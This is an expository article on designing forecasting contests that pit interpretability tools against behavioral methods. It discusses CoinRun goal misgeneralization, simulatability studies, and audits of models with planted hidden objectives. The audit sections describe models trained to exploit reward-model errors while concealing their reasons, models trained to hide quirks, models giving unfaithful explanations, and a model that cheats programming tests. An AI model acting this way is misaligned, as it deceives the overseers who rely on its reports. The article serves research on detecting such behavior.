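# Designing prediction contests between interpretability and behavioral methods

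## What a prediction contest is meant to settle

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained machine-learning model by examining its internal workings. Its practitioners often claim that this can show how the model will act in new situations. A prediction contest tests that claim by having two sides forecast what the same model will do on a new kind of input. The interpretability side may read the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input. The behavioral side sees only inputs, outputs and any facts about the training that both sides have agreed to share. Once both sides have committed to their forecasts, someone runs the model and scores them.

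Anyone who deploys a model has to judge how it will act in conditions the tests didn't cover. Passing the tests is weak evidence of this, because quite different goals can produce the same test results.

### Two goals with one training record

The usual example comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, presented at ICML 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent starts at the left edge of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to the end wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent dodged hazards as competently as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to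 the end of the level. Its skills had carried over to the new levels without the goal its trainers intended, a failure the researchers call goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this example to explain how an AI system can come to pursue the wrong goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, put the problem formally. Let R be a reward for getting the coin and R′ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. Write π for the trained agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, and π(R) and π(R′) for the policies that would earn the most of each reward. Then:

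- on the training levels, π ≈ π(R) ≈ π(R′);
- on the levels with the coin moved, π ≈ π(R′), while π(R) does something different.

An observer who sees the agent only on levels like those used in training can never learn which reward its behavior tracks, no matter how long they watch.

Even the right test can mislead if nobody has a comparison to hand. When Armstrong and colleagues ran an ordinary agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved, it got the coin in 59.13% of them, which looks like partial success. A crude policy that did nothing except move and jump to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that happened to lie in its way, and in one recorded level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. (Armstrong's company owns the algorithm that the paper offers as a remedy, but these two figures do not depend on it.)

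The failure also depended on where the coins were placed during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A separate replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) produced an agent that could find coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth. Someone who knew the coin positions used in training would have had a very good clue to whether the agent would fail, without examining the network.

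### Reading the network, or extrapolating from outside

Interpretability methods provide different kinds of information about a network. An attribution map marks the parts of an input that most affect an output. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property, such as whether a sentence is about a doctor. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, few of them active at once, and researchers attach a description to each. Researchers can also change an activation and observe how the output changes. These methods support claims about what the network computes on inputs already studied. A contest tests whether those claims can be extended to forecasts about inputs that nobody has studied.

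Behavioral extrapolation predicts what a model will do from what it has done and how its developers trained it. For *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to reach objects of a given color and shape in a maze, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then recorded which object each agent went to in 276 kinds of maze, one for every pair of 24 objects. Their forecasting method takes only an agent's training history as input. It simulates how ten numbers, one for each color or shape, change during training, and uses them to calculate the probability that the agent reaches either object. The method has 57 settings, compared with 4.8 million parameters in each agent's network, and Brown and Young fitted those settings to the observed choices of other agents. Even with settings fitted only to agents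 trained in one stage, the method could forecast the preferences of agents trained in two. These are toy agents, all of one architecture, and Brown and Young acknowledge that the forecasts were imperfect. Still, behavioral forecasts of this quality would be hard to beat, and an interpretability method that beat only a naive guesser would not have shown much.

Extrapolation can also mislead. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following color rather than shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape tended to matter more than color. A forecaster who applied a rule of thumb from one set of mazes to the other would probably have predicted the wrong object.

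### Why an explanation after the fact decides little

The coin agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates over 950 images and found them much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, with no discernible difference depending on whether a coin was visible. Suppose an analyst who already knew about the moved coin explained that the agent heads for the end wall because the critic's reward estimates are high there. That explanation would draw on real measurements from inside the model, and it would fit both the training levels and the levels with the coin moved.

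The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just to the left of the wall, so an agent acting on that estimate would have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through.

The episode is no defeat for interpretability, because the critic does not choose the moves, a careful reader of the network would have examined the actor too, and nobody had asked for a forecast beforehand. An observer who had only watched the agent play was no better placed to make one. "Go right" and "go to the wall" describe the same behavior until the wall opens. After that, either observer can choose the description that fits and claim the evidence had shown it all along. A good explanation of a known result therefore does little to rank interpretability against behavioral methods.

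### The parts of a contest

A contest removes that freedom by making both sides commit to their predictions before there is a result to fit. The permeable wall can illustrate this if we imagine that nobody has opened it yet.

1. The target model is the trained system whose behavior the two sides forecast. Here it is the coin agent, with its weights frozen.
2. The shift is a change from the inputs on which the model was trained or studied (in-distribution inputs) to a different kind (out-of-distribution inputs). Here the new levels have an end wall that lets the agent through.
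3. The question concerns something an observer can check: when the agent reaches such a wall, will it go on to the other side?
4. The two sides get different evidence. The interpretability side has the weights, and activations from ordinary levels. The behavioral side has recordings of play and the agreed facts about training, including where the coin always lay.
5. Each side seals a forecast, in the form of a probability, so that it can no longer change it.
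6. The organizers produce the outcome by running the agent in the new levels, which they have held out, that is, kept from both sides until the forecasts were fixed.
7. A score, whose formula everyone knew in advance, measures how far each forecast lay from the outcome.

Suppose the behavioral side cannot choose between its two accounts and gives a 0.5 probability that the agent goes through, while the interpretability side trusts the critic and gives 0.1. The agent goes through. If forecasts are scored by their squared distance from the truth, where lower is better, the behavioral side gets 0.25 and the interpretability side gets 0.81. These forecasts are invented. An interpretability side that had also studied the actor might have answered 0.95 and won easily.

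Organizers can set up rival teams, or they can give the same forecaster an interpretability tool in one condition and withhold it in the other. In the second design, the tool's uplift is the gain in forecast quality. In both designs, contestants have to predict how a model will behave. Investigators in a blind audit instead have to find a planted objective, a goal that someone deliberately trained into a model, without being told what it is.

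### Simulatability

The idea that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps someone predict the model is older than these contests, and is called simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when "a person can predict its behavior on new inputs". They tested this with forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and predicts the model's output, and counterfactual simulation, in which the person first sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the model's output on an altered version of the input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) adds that a good explanation should reveal how the model reasons on inputs other than the one explained, and that the expectations it creates should be correct.

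Researchers usually express simulatability as a difference. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where a second model stands in for the human, it is

Sim = accuracy of the predictor trained with explanations − accuracy of the predictor trained without them,

with both predictors facing the same test inputs. The subtraction is essential, since a predictor may do well for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation.

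Hase and Bansal measured how much explanations improved 32 students' forecasts of a model's decisions, collecting more than 2,100 answers. The students studied examples of the decisions and made forecasts, then studied the same examples with explanations and made forecasts again. The test cases were different from the explained ones, and the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half, so a student could not succeed just by giving the correct answer. Few of the five explanation methods clearly helped. LIME, which imitates a model near one input with a simple linear formula, raised accuracy by about 11 points on income records but by only one point on film reviews, well within the margin of error. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, so it would be a mistake to settle a dispute over interpretability by asking experts which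 account they find convincing.

LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so a contest would class it as a behavioral method. Evidence that explanations improve simulatability is therefore not necessarily evidence that reading weights and activations helps.

Language models have since taken over much of the human's role in these tests, but they can sometimes predict a model's decisions without any explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate text classifiers. On several datasets, the simulators scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the class names. The test sets held equal numbers of right and wrong decisions, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, it had to reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations helped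 little. When Poché and colleagues replaced the class names with neutral labels to force the simulators to use the explanations, a sham explanation that only revealed the hidden class name beat every genuine method.

A contest differs from these studies in two ways. First, Hase and Bansal, like Poché and colleagues, drew their test cases from the same datasets as the examples, or edited such cases, whereas a contest tests the model on a different kind of input. Second, a simulatability study compares a predictor that has the explanation with the same predictor without it, whereas the behavioral side in a contest may run its own experiments and build something like Brown and Young's forecasting method.

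### Falsifiable, reproducible, predictive

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a position paper by Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), asks for something close to simulatability from interpretability research as a whole. It argues that if researchers want to evaluate models by their internals, their claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and the finding holds under small disturbances and changes of data. The paper uses "predictive" in the scientific sense, rather than the machine learning sense in which any model output is a prediction. A claim is predictive if it specifies what should happen under stated conditions, so that the result counts for or against it.

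Their example is a system that translates from English into Spanish and has to give "the doctor" a gender. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that a certain neuron's activation makes the system choose the masculine article. One researcher reads the neuron as a detector of doctors, in which case the system is biased. Another reads it as a detector of men, in which case the system may not be biased. Both readings fit every training sentence, and both would fit again on a second run. They predict different translations only for sentences unlike the training data, such as one about a female doctor. This is the same ambiguity as with the coin and the right-hand wall, except that it now lies inside the network, so looking inside did not remove it.

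The paper also grades four families of methods, and none meets all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which pass each decision through concepts that experts have named | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention patterns, which show how much weight a network gives to each part of its input | no | no | no |
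| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

These grades are judgments. Lee and colleagues did not test any of the four against a behavioral forecaster, and their whole case depends on interpretability methods becoming more trustworthy than they are now. Contests could replace the opinions in the last column with measurements.

### What a contest leaves open

A side can win a prediction contest without understanding the model's mechanism. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used attention patterns, which have the worst grades in the table, to forecast how small networks would classify unfamiliar strings of parentheses. Some of those patterns turned out to work against the rule they signaled. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what the model will do, but it matters a good deal to someone who wants to repair the model, because removing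 such a pattern would strengthen the behavior they hoped to weaken. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses forward simulation as its main measure, but acknowledges that prediction is only one of several abilities that make up understanding.

A method that loses a prediction contest can still be useful. Interpretability methods, for example, can also be used to edit models. Lee and colleagues cite work on X-rays of arthritic knees in which a concept bottleneck model improved significantly after medical experts corrected its predictions. They also cite a set of sparse autoencoders for computer code that researchers used to improve a language model's handling of regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. A behavioral method might have predicted all of the original errors without identifying a component to adjust. Edits need a separate test of whether the repair works and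 keeps working on other inputs, and Lee and colleagues report that steering a model through its activations often fails that test.

Interpretability can also suggest questions. In the translation example, a researcher who noticed that the network's features for gender and profession were entangled could write test sentences about female doctors before anyone had thought to look for the bias. A contest gives no credit for this if its organizers write all the questions. If the behavioral side forecasts the answers just as well, the score will be a tie, even though people might not have thought to ask the questions without looking inside the network.

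## Choosing the models: planted objectives and blind audits

The organizers of a contest must first choose which models the two sides will forecast. If they plant an objective in a model, they can write questions whose answers should depend on it and check whether a contestant has found it. Researchers call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the animals that biologists breed for experiments. The organizers can instead use a model from ordinary training, like the coin agent, but then nobody knows the cause of a behavior until experiments reveal it.

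Much of the evidence on whether interpretability tools help comes from models with planted objectives, and a good part of it comes from blind audits.

### A model trained to please its graders

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind audit in which a red team trained a model in secret and four blue teams investigated it. The red team drew on the way developers commonly train chatbots, using a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgment, to score the chatbot's answers. A chatbot can learn to exploit any mistakes the reward model makes. The red team invented 52 such mistakes, including that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette.

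The team started from Claude 3.5 Haiku and changed it in several steps:

1. It taught the model, through documents that a language model had written, that reward models really do make these 52 mistakes.
2. It trained the model to exploit 47 of them.
3. Alongside this, it trained the model never to admit its reasons, because the model otherwise readily said that it wanted a high score. Part of this training taught the model that reward models penalize such admissions.

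The blue teams knew nothing about this training, and their access to the model and its data varied. Only three of the four could study a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviors and had to submit the root cause of that behavior, along with a list of everything else the model did wrong for the same reason. To answer fully, a team had to identify the mistakes of reward models as the cause and list all 52 behaviors.

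The teams chatted with the model and cataloged its odd answers. They asked it to rate its own personality, and its rating for sycophancy was 8.5 out of 10. They also wrote the opening of its answer as a private note about what not to mention, and its continuation sometimes included a reminder not to mention reward models. Some teams used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features.

Three of the four teams gave the correct answer, and the team without the training data failed. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the data that described the reward models' mistakes, because they could then read the full list or ask the model for it. In the best-performing team, one researcher found these documents after 90 minutes. That team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched through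 the features that became active. One of those features was also active on training documents about reward-model mistakes.

This result did not show an advantage for interpretability, because an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, found the documents just as well from the same sentence. Sparse autoencoders did better when the researchers started from a chocolate omelette recipe. Semantic search returned only other recipes, whereas the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model mistakes. By switching those features on and off, the researchers showed that the features caused the model to add the chocolate. Anthropic concludes that the work does not show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice, and it warns against reading much into the relative performance of four teams.

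The audit is mainly a warning to contest organizers about training data. If the data contain a written description of the objective, a contestant can win by searching for it. If organizers give the data to only one side, the contest will measure how much access to the data helps.

### The forecast inside the audit

The red team also had to make sure that it had planted one objective and not 47 separate habits. Both accounts predict the same behavior on the 47 mistakes that the model learned to exploit. They come apart on the other five, which the model had read about without any training in exploiting them:

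- if the model learned separate habits, it should exploit the 47 mistakes and no others;
- if it learned to please reward models, it should exploit all 52, and also any new mistake that it hears about later.

The red team tested the model on the five held-out mistakes and on new ones that the team introduced only at test time. The model exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit. The documents alone had not made it do so, which suggests that the second round of training taught it something more general than 47 habits. The only link between the 52 behaviors was that the model had been told reward models score them highly.

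This check is itself a forecast under distribution shift. The claim about the model's goal was used to predict what the model would do in situations where training had never rewarded the behavior, and the prediction could have failed. Holding back five mistakes served the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun, and the red team planned it before it finished training the model.

The check was not yet a contest, because the red team forecast with full knowledge of the training and had no rival. The blue teams came a little closer, because each had to list the model's other bad behaviors. But the successful teams got their lists from the data or from the model itself, so the lists are no evidence that they could have predicted any of those behaviors. To turn the check into a contest, organizers could tell both sides about the 47 mistakes and ask for the probability that the model exploits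 each of the other five. They would need to mix in some mistakes that the model had never read about, because otherwise a forecaster who gave every mistake a probability of 100% would get a perfect score.

### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

An audit by human teams is expensive, and the same people cannot repeat it once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an automated investigator and the single model with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a language model from Meta. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviors. Some, such as flattery, appear in many answers. Others depend on context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally.

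Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways, by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) either on conversations that demonstrated the behavior or on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behavior. Supervised fine-tuning used only answers that hid the behavior, while a method called KTO also penalized answers that revealed it. Applying the four combinations to 14 behaviors produced 56 models. The models trained on documents revealed their behavior on about 51% of test prompts before this secrecy training, compared with about 2% after KTO.

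The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target model in all 13 tool configurations, and in 12 of them it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments), it had to reduce its findings to ten guesses. It succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess described the planted behavior. The researchers ran every configuration 16 times on each target model.

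Some of these tools were white-box, meaning they read or changed the target model's activations, and would belong to the interpretability side of a contest. Black-box tools use only inputs and outputs. Among these, prefilling supplies the start of the model's answer, user sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a plain text. In the scaffolded versions of these black-box tools, a helper model writes many different prompts, runs them and gives the investigator the results.

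With chat alone, the investigator found the behavior in 35.5% of runs. Scaffolded text completion raised this to 58.0%, scaffolded user sampling to 53.2% and scaffolded prefilling to 51.6%. Without the scaffolding, the same three tools left the rate at about 35%. The investigator had lacked a good supply of prompts. No white-box tool did as well as the scaffolded ones, and one white-box tool, which pushes the model's activations toward honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

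The value of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. The table gives the average change in success rate across the five white-box tools, compared with chat alone.

| How the model learned the behavior | Secrecy training by supervised fine-tuning | Secrecy training by KTO |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| From conversations demonstrating it | roughly no change | −3.8 points |

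A study that included only the models in the top left cell would have concluded that white-box tools help. Even with those models, the investigator could find the answer in other ways. One of them expresses skepticism about AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. The investigator exposed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, in 8 after adding a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which don't look inside the model, each exposed it in 15.

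Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools turned up good evidence when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the investigator, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that the investigator often ignored a tool. In two thirds of the runs where it had the plain text-completion tool, it never used it. Another cause was noisy evidence. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to misconduct they did not engage in, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one target model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. Its sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

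Contest organizers should therefore score the forecasts that someone makes with a tool, not the tool's output. The gap also makes a loss harder to interpret, since the interpretability side may have had useful information and used it badly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents become more capable, which would be a reason to repeat a contest with a stronger forecaster before rejecting a tool.

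### Pando: forecasting decisions from ten examples

In AuditBench, the investigator has to name a behavior. The task in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) is much closer to a prediction contest because the forecaster must predict a model's decisions. The researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a small language model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. Each input describes a case in ten fields, such as the level of oversight or the estimated risk. Each model learned a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A tree that uses three fields might lead to "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70.

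The models also differed in how they explained their answers. In the faithful condition, a model learned to follow its answer with the true reason. In the unfaithful condition, it learned to give a confident reason based on fields that its tree does not use. In the third condition, it learned only to answer. There were 20 models for each combination of condition, topic and number of fields, or 720 in total.

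Zhong and colleagues varied the explanations because a forecaster might learn a model's rule simply by asking. An interpretability tool could then seem useful when it had only repeated what the model would have said. They express this as a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the examples of the model's decisions, V its explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible forecaster with the evidence in brackets. Then

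0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The conditional mutual information I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output reveals about the decision to someone who already has everything else. If it reveals nothing more, the best possible forecaster gains nothing. A gain of five points requires the tool to supply at least 0.005 nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. This limit applies only to ideal forecasters. A real forecaster may not have used the examples fully, in which case a tool can help without revealing anything new.

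For each model, Zhong and colleagues prepared 100 inputs. The forecaster saw the model's decisions on ten of them, picked at random, and predicted the other 90. To make the predictions, GPT-5.1 proposed a rule from the ten examples and any tool output, and GPT-4.1 applied it. The transcript-only baseline was a forecaster that saw the examples but nothing from inside the model. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with margins of error of about two points.

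| Evidence added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (transcript-only baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation, obtained by prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
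| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but the forecaster assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When explanations were faithful, asking for them worked best. When they were absent or unfaithful, the gradient methods beat the baseline by roughly three to five points. These methods, which include a refined version called relevance patching, estimate how much each field contributes to the model's preference for "yes" over "no". The other white-box methods never beat the baseline by more than about half a point. They include the logit lens, which converts activations at intermediate layers into the words they favor, and circuit tracing, which follows influence from feature to feature.

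To find out why these methods failed, Zhong and colleagues used each method to score the importance of each field, then measured what explained the variation in scores. Whether the field was part of the model's rule explained more than half of the variation for relevance patching, but only about 2% for the logit lens, where the identity of the field explained 47%. The logit lens mostly detected that the input mentioned, say, a car's color, whether or not color affected the decision.

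The forecaster in the last row of the table is a program that uses no language model. It searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote among them. It has no access to the network, but it assumes the right kind of rule. It came within 2.6 points of relevance patching when there were no explanations and within 0.2 points when explanations were unfaithful. Much of relevance patching's advantage over the baseline could therefore have come from better use of the same examples rather than from gradients. Organizers have to settle beforehand which facts about training the behavioral side knows, such as whether it knows that the target models follow decision trees.

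Gradients helped more when there were fewer examples. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led the baseline by about ten points in the models with absent or unfaithful explanations. An automated search through 78 variants added only another point or two.

Pando takes its ten examples and 90 test cases from the same set of inputs, so it does not test whether a forecaster can predict how the model will treat unfamiliar kinds of input. For example, a tree learned from ordinary inputs might not describe the model's behavior on inputs with a missing field.

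### Naming a goal and forecasting conduct

A forecaster can be good at identifying what drives a model and still be poor at predicting its behavior. Pando shows this. Zhong and colleagues scored the forecaster's predictions by accuracy and its proposed rule by F1, which falls when the rule omits relevant fields or includes irrelevant ones. In the models without explanations, relevance patching raised F1 by 16.8 points over the baseline but accuracy by only 4.7.

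The difference was greatest for trees that use four fields. Relevance patching raised F1 on these trees from 34.0 to 56.7, but accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8, where chance is about 50. Such a tree has 15 decision points, each of which can have its own threshold, so a forecaster who knows the four fields still has to work out how they combine.

The same is true of the model that Anthropic trained. A forecaster who knows only that it tries to please reward models cannot predict what it will do with an omelette recipe. The forecaster also has to know that the model associates chocolate with high scores, and to judge how often this outweighs the rest of its training. Someone who has watched the model put chocolate in twenty recipes can forecast the next one well without knowing its goal. Knowing the goal becomes valuable for predicting behavior on reward-model mistakes that nobody has yet seen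 the model exploit.

Audits also reward a different kind of answer than forecasting contests do. AuditBench gives full credit if any of ten guesses is right, so an investigator loses nothing by adding nine wrong ones. A forecaster who spread probability across ten outcomes in the same way would score badly. Audit results are therefore only indirect evidence of whether interpretability can forecast behavior. Organizers who want to test both auditing and forecasting could have each contestant submit a sealed explanation of the model along with their forecasts, then score the two separately.

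### The marks that planting leaves

Planting an objective can leave marks inside a model that ordinary training would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had been through fine-tuning on a narrow subject, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

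δ = h(fine-tuned model) − h(original model).

They averaged δ over the texts at each of the first five tokens, in a middle layer. Then they translated the averages into words, or added them to the activations while the fine-tuned model was writing. Either technique tended to reveal the subject of the training, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For one model, which had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences, the translated words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An automated investigator with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the broad aim of the training as investigators that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details.

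Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to a theme that all the training examples share. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the models got worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but sometimes weakened the behavior the training was meant to instill.

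In a contest, an interpretability side with access to the original model could use these traces to identify the subject of the fine-tuning, and might make good forecasts from that alone. This would help little if the model's odd behavior came from a broad mixture of data, or if there were no suitable original to compare it with. Winning on narrowly fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence that the interpretability side would win on ordinary ones.

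A method that loses on planted models may not also fail in real audits. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle in a simplified setting such as Pando are unlikely to solve the harder problems of real audits. That would follow if planted models were easier to interpret in every respect, but other work suggests that how easy they are to interpret depends heavily on the training recipe.

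### The same habit from different recipes

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training recipe matters. They used seven recipes to train 61 small models, each with one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. The most realistic recipe repeated one of the original training stages of OLMo, a language model with public training data, with examples of the habit mixed into that stage's data. The other recipes added the habit after the original training.

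Strong habits are easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often, almost all within six percentage points of the lifelike version. The habit was still much easier to detect with interpretability methods in some versions than in others. The lifelike version was usually among the hardest for activation oracles and for steering with activation differences, but otherwise the ranking of training recipes changed with the habit, the interpretability method and the original model. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the variation.

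They also produced 96 models by distillation, in which a new model learns from the responses of one that already has the habit. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in models distilled from trained ones, compared with 41.1% in directly trained models of the same architecture, possibly because direct training uses stylistically unnatural data that leaves its own traces in the model, while a distilled model learns only from its teacher's ordinary-looking answers.

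Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy Minder and colleagues favored, did not reliably make the habit harder to identify. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the habit clearly harder to identify in two, clearly easier in two, and about the same in the other four. Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of habit-related and unrelated data, which was much more unrelated data than the smallest amount that had worked for Minder and colleagues.

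These models are small by current standards, with about a billion parameters, and their habits are harmless. But the AuditBench results are similar for a model with 70 billion parameters, where changing the recipe also reversed the sign of the average white-box effect. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models from many recipes, including distilled ones, and reporting how strongly each model shows its habit. For a contest, this means sampling recipes as well as questions. Fifty questions about one planted model can show who forecasts that model better, but they provide little evidence about models from a different recipe.

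### Checking that a planted model is still a normal model

Planting can also damage a model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 of Pando's models and found that they had lost some of their ability to chat, and that their reasoning on school mathematics problems had become easy to tell from the original model's. They largely repaired the damage by retraining the models with the same rules using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

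The damage may have affected the results for both sides. A model trained to give only "yes" or "no" may offer no explanation when asked for one, which handicaps a behavioral forecaster. The damage may also handicap the logit lens, which improved most at recovering the rule in the models whose general knowledge and chat quality improved most after retraining. Wang and colleagues found a similar correlation in 19 models from the Lottery suite, where more normal models tended to be more readable.

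This is hard to reconcile with the finding that lifelike training usually makes habits less readable. The two papers measure different things, though, since a model can keep its general abilities even if it acquired its habit artificially. Wang and colleagues also caution that their results are correlations, and in another set of models they found that the direction of the relationship depended on the behavior. Still, a method's failure on a damaged model does not reliably predict its failure on a healthy one, which weakens the argument that losses on planted models carry over to harder cases.

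That other set consists of medical models with planted biases that a real system could plausibly pick up in training, such as favoring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Wang and colleagues trained the models only on which answer to choose, not on how to reason, so that their reasoning would stay close to the original model's. They then gave an automated investigator 163 of these models. All three white-box tools helped it recover the racial bias, but one of them, steering toward honesty, made its results worse for the age bias.

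Wang and colleagues recommend several precautions. Organizers should compare a planted model with its original on general knowledge, conversation and the style of its reasoning, and should test that the bias disappears when its trigger does. They prefer preference optimization to supervised fine-tuning and advise against routinely mixing in chat data, which made the reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. Finally, they suggest moving the trained weights part of the way back toward the original:

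W = (1 − q) · W(original) + q · W(planted), with q between 0 and 1.

One model's age bias stayed at full strength down to q = 0.8 and fell below the required level at 0.6. As q decreased, accuracy on medical questions recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's. So a model can keep its planted behavior while losing some of the side effects. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the checks are only proxies for realism. A developer could optimize for them without making a model more realistic.

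### Behaviors that nobody planted

Even with better recipes for planting behaviors, the organizers still choose which behavior to plant. An ordinarily trained model has whatever habits its training produced, including some that nobody would have thought to plant. Models with planted behaviors also have a few of these habits. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove their starting model's existing quirks, so their investigator could find a real problem and get no credit because it was not the planted one.

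This is less of a problem for a forecasting contest than for an audit, because judges can grade a forecast by running the model, while grading an explanation requires knowing the true cause. It is hard, though, to find questions with uncertain answers, because without a planted objective the organizers do not know where the model's behavior is likely to change. Most questions about an ordinary model may have predictable answers that both sides get right.

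Organizers need experiments to find out why an ordinary model behaves as it does. They can vary one detail of an input at a time, or retrain the model on altered data, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in 2% of the training levels. Retraining is expensive for large models and requires the original data, which most developers do not publish. Brown and Young controlled the training history of their maze agents, then measured the preference that emerged without choosing it themselves. Organizers could do the same with small language models by training them on data that fit two goals equally well.

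Models with planted objectives are still useful for testing the contest itself. If the interpretability side cannot beat the behavioral side when the answer is certainly in the weights and the behavioral side has few clues, the tools or the forecasters are probably at fault. The set should also include some models with no planted objective. Otherwise, contestants will know that every model has one and forecast odd behavior everywhere, which would usually be wrong for an ordinary model.

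## Writing questions that separate two accounts of a model's goal

The same goal can lead to many different acts, so organizers can't score the claim "the model tries to please its raters" by running the model once. They first have to work out what the model would do in a particular situation if the claim were true, and what it would do if a rival claim were true. They can then ask about an act on which the two predictions differ.

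### An invented assistant

In an invented example, a property company uses a language model to answer tenants' questions about their leases. During training, human raters gave high marks to correct, clear answers. The model may be trying to help the tenant or trying to get a high mark, and both accounts of its goal fit this record. If a tenant asks when the rent is due and the lease gives a date, the model will state the date under either account.

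Suppose two clauses of a lease contradict each other on whether the tenant may leave early. The company tells the model that raters mark down any answer without a definite yes or no. The tenant writes that they are about to sign for another flat and want to hear about any doubt. A model whose goal is to help should point out the contradiction, while a model whose goal is a high mark should pick yes or no and leave it out.

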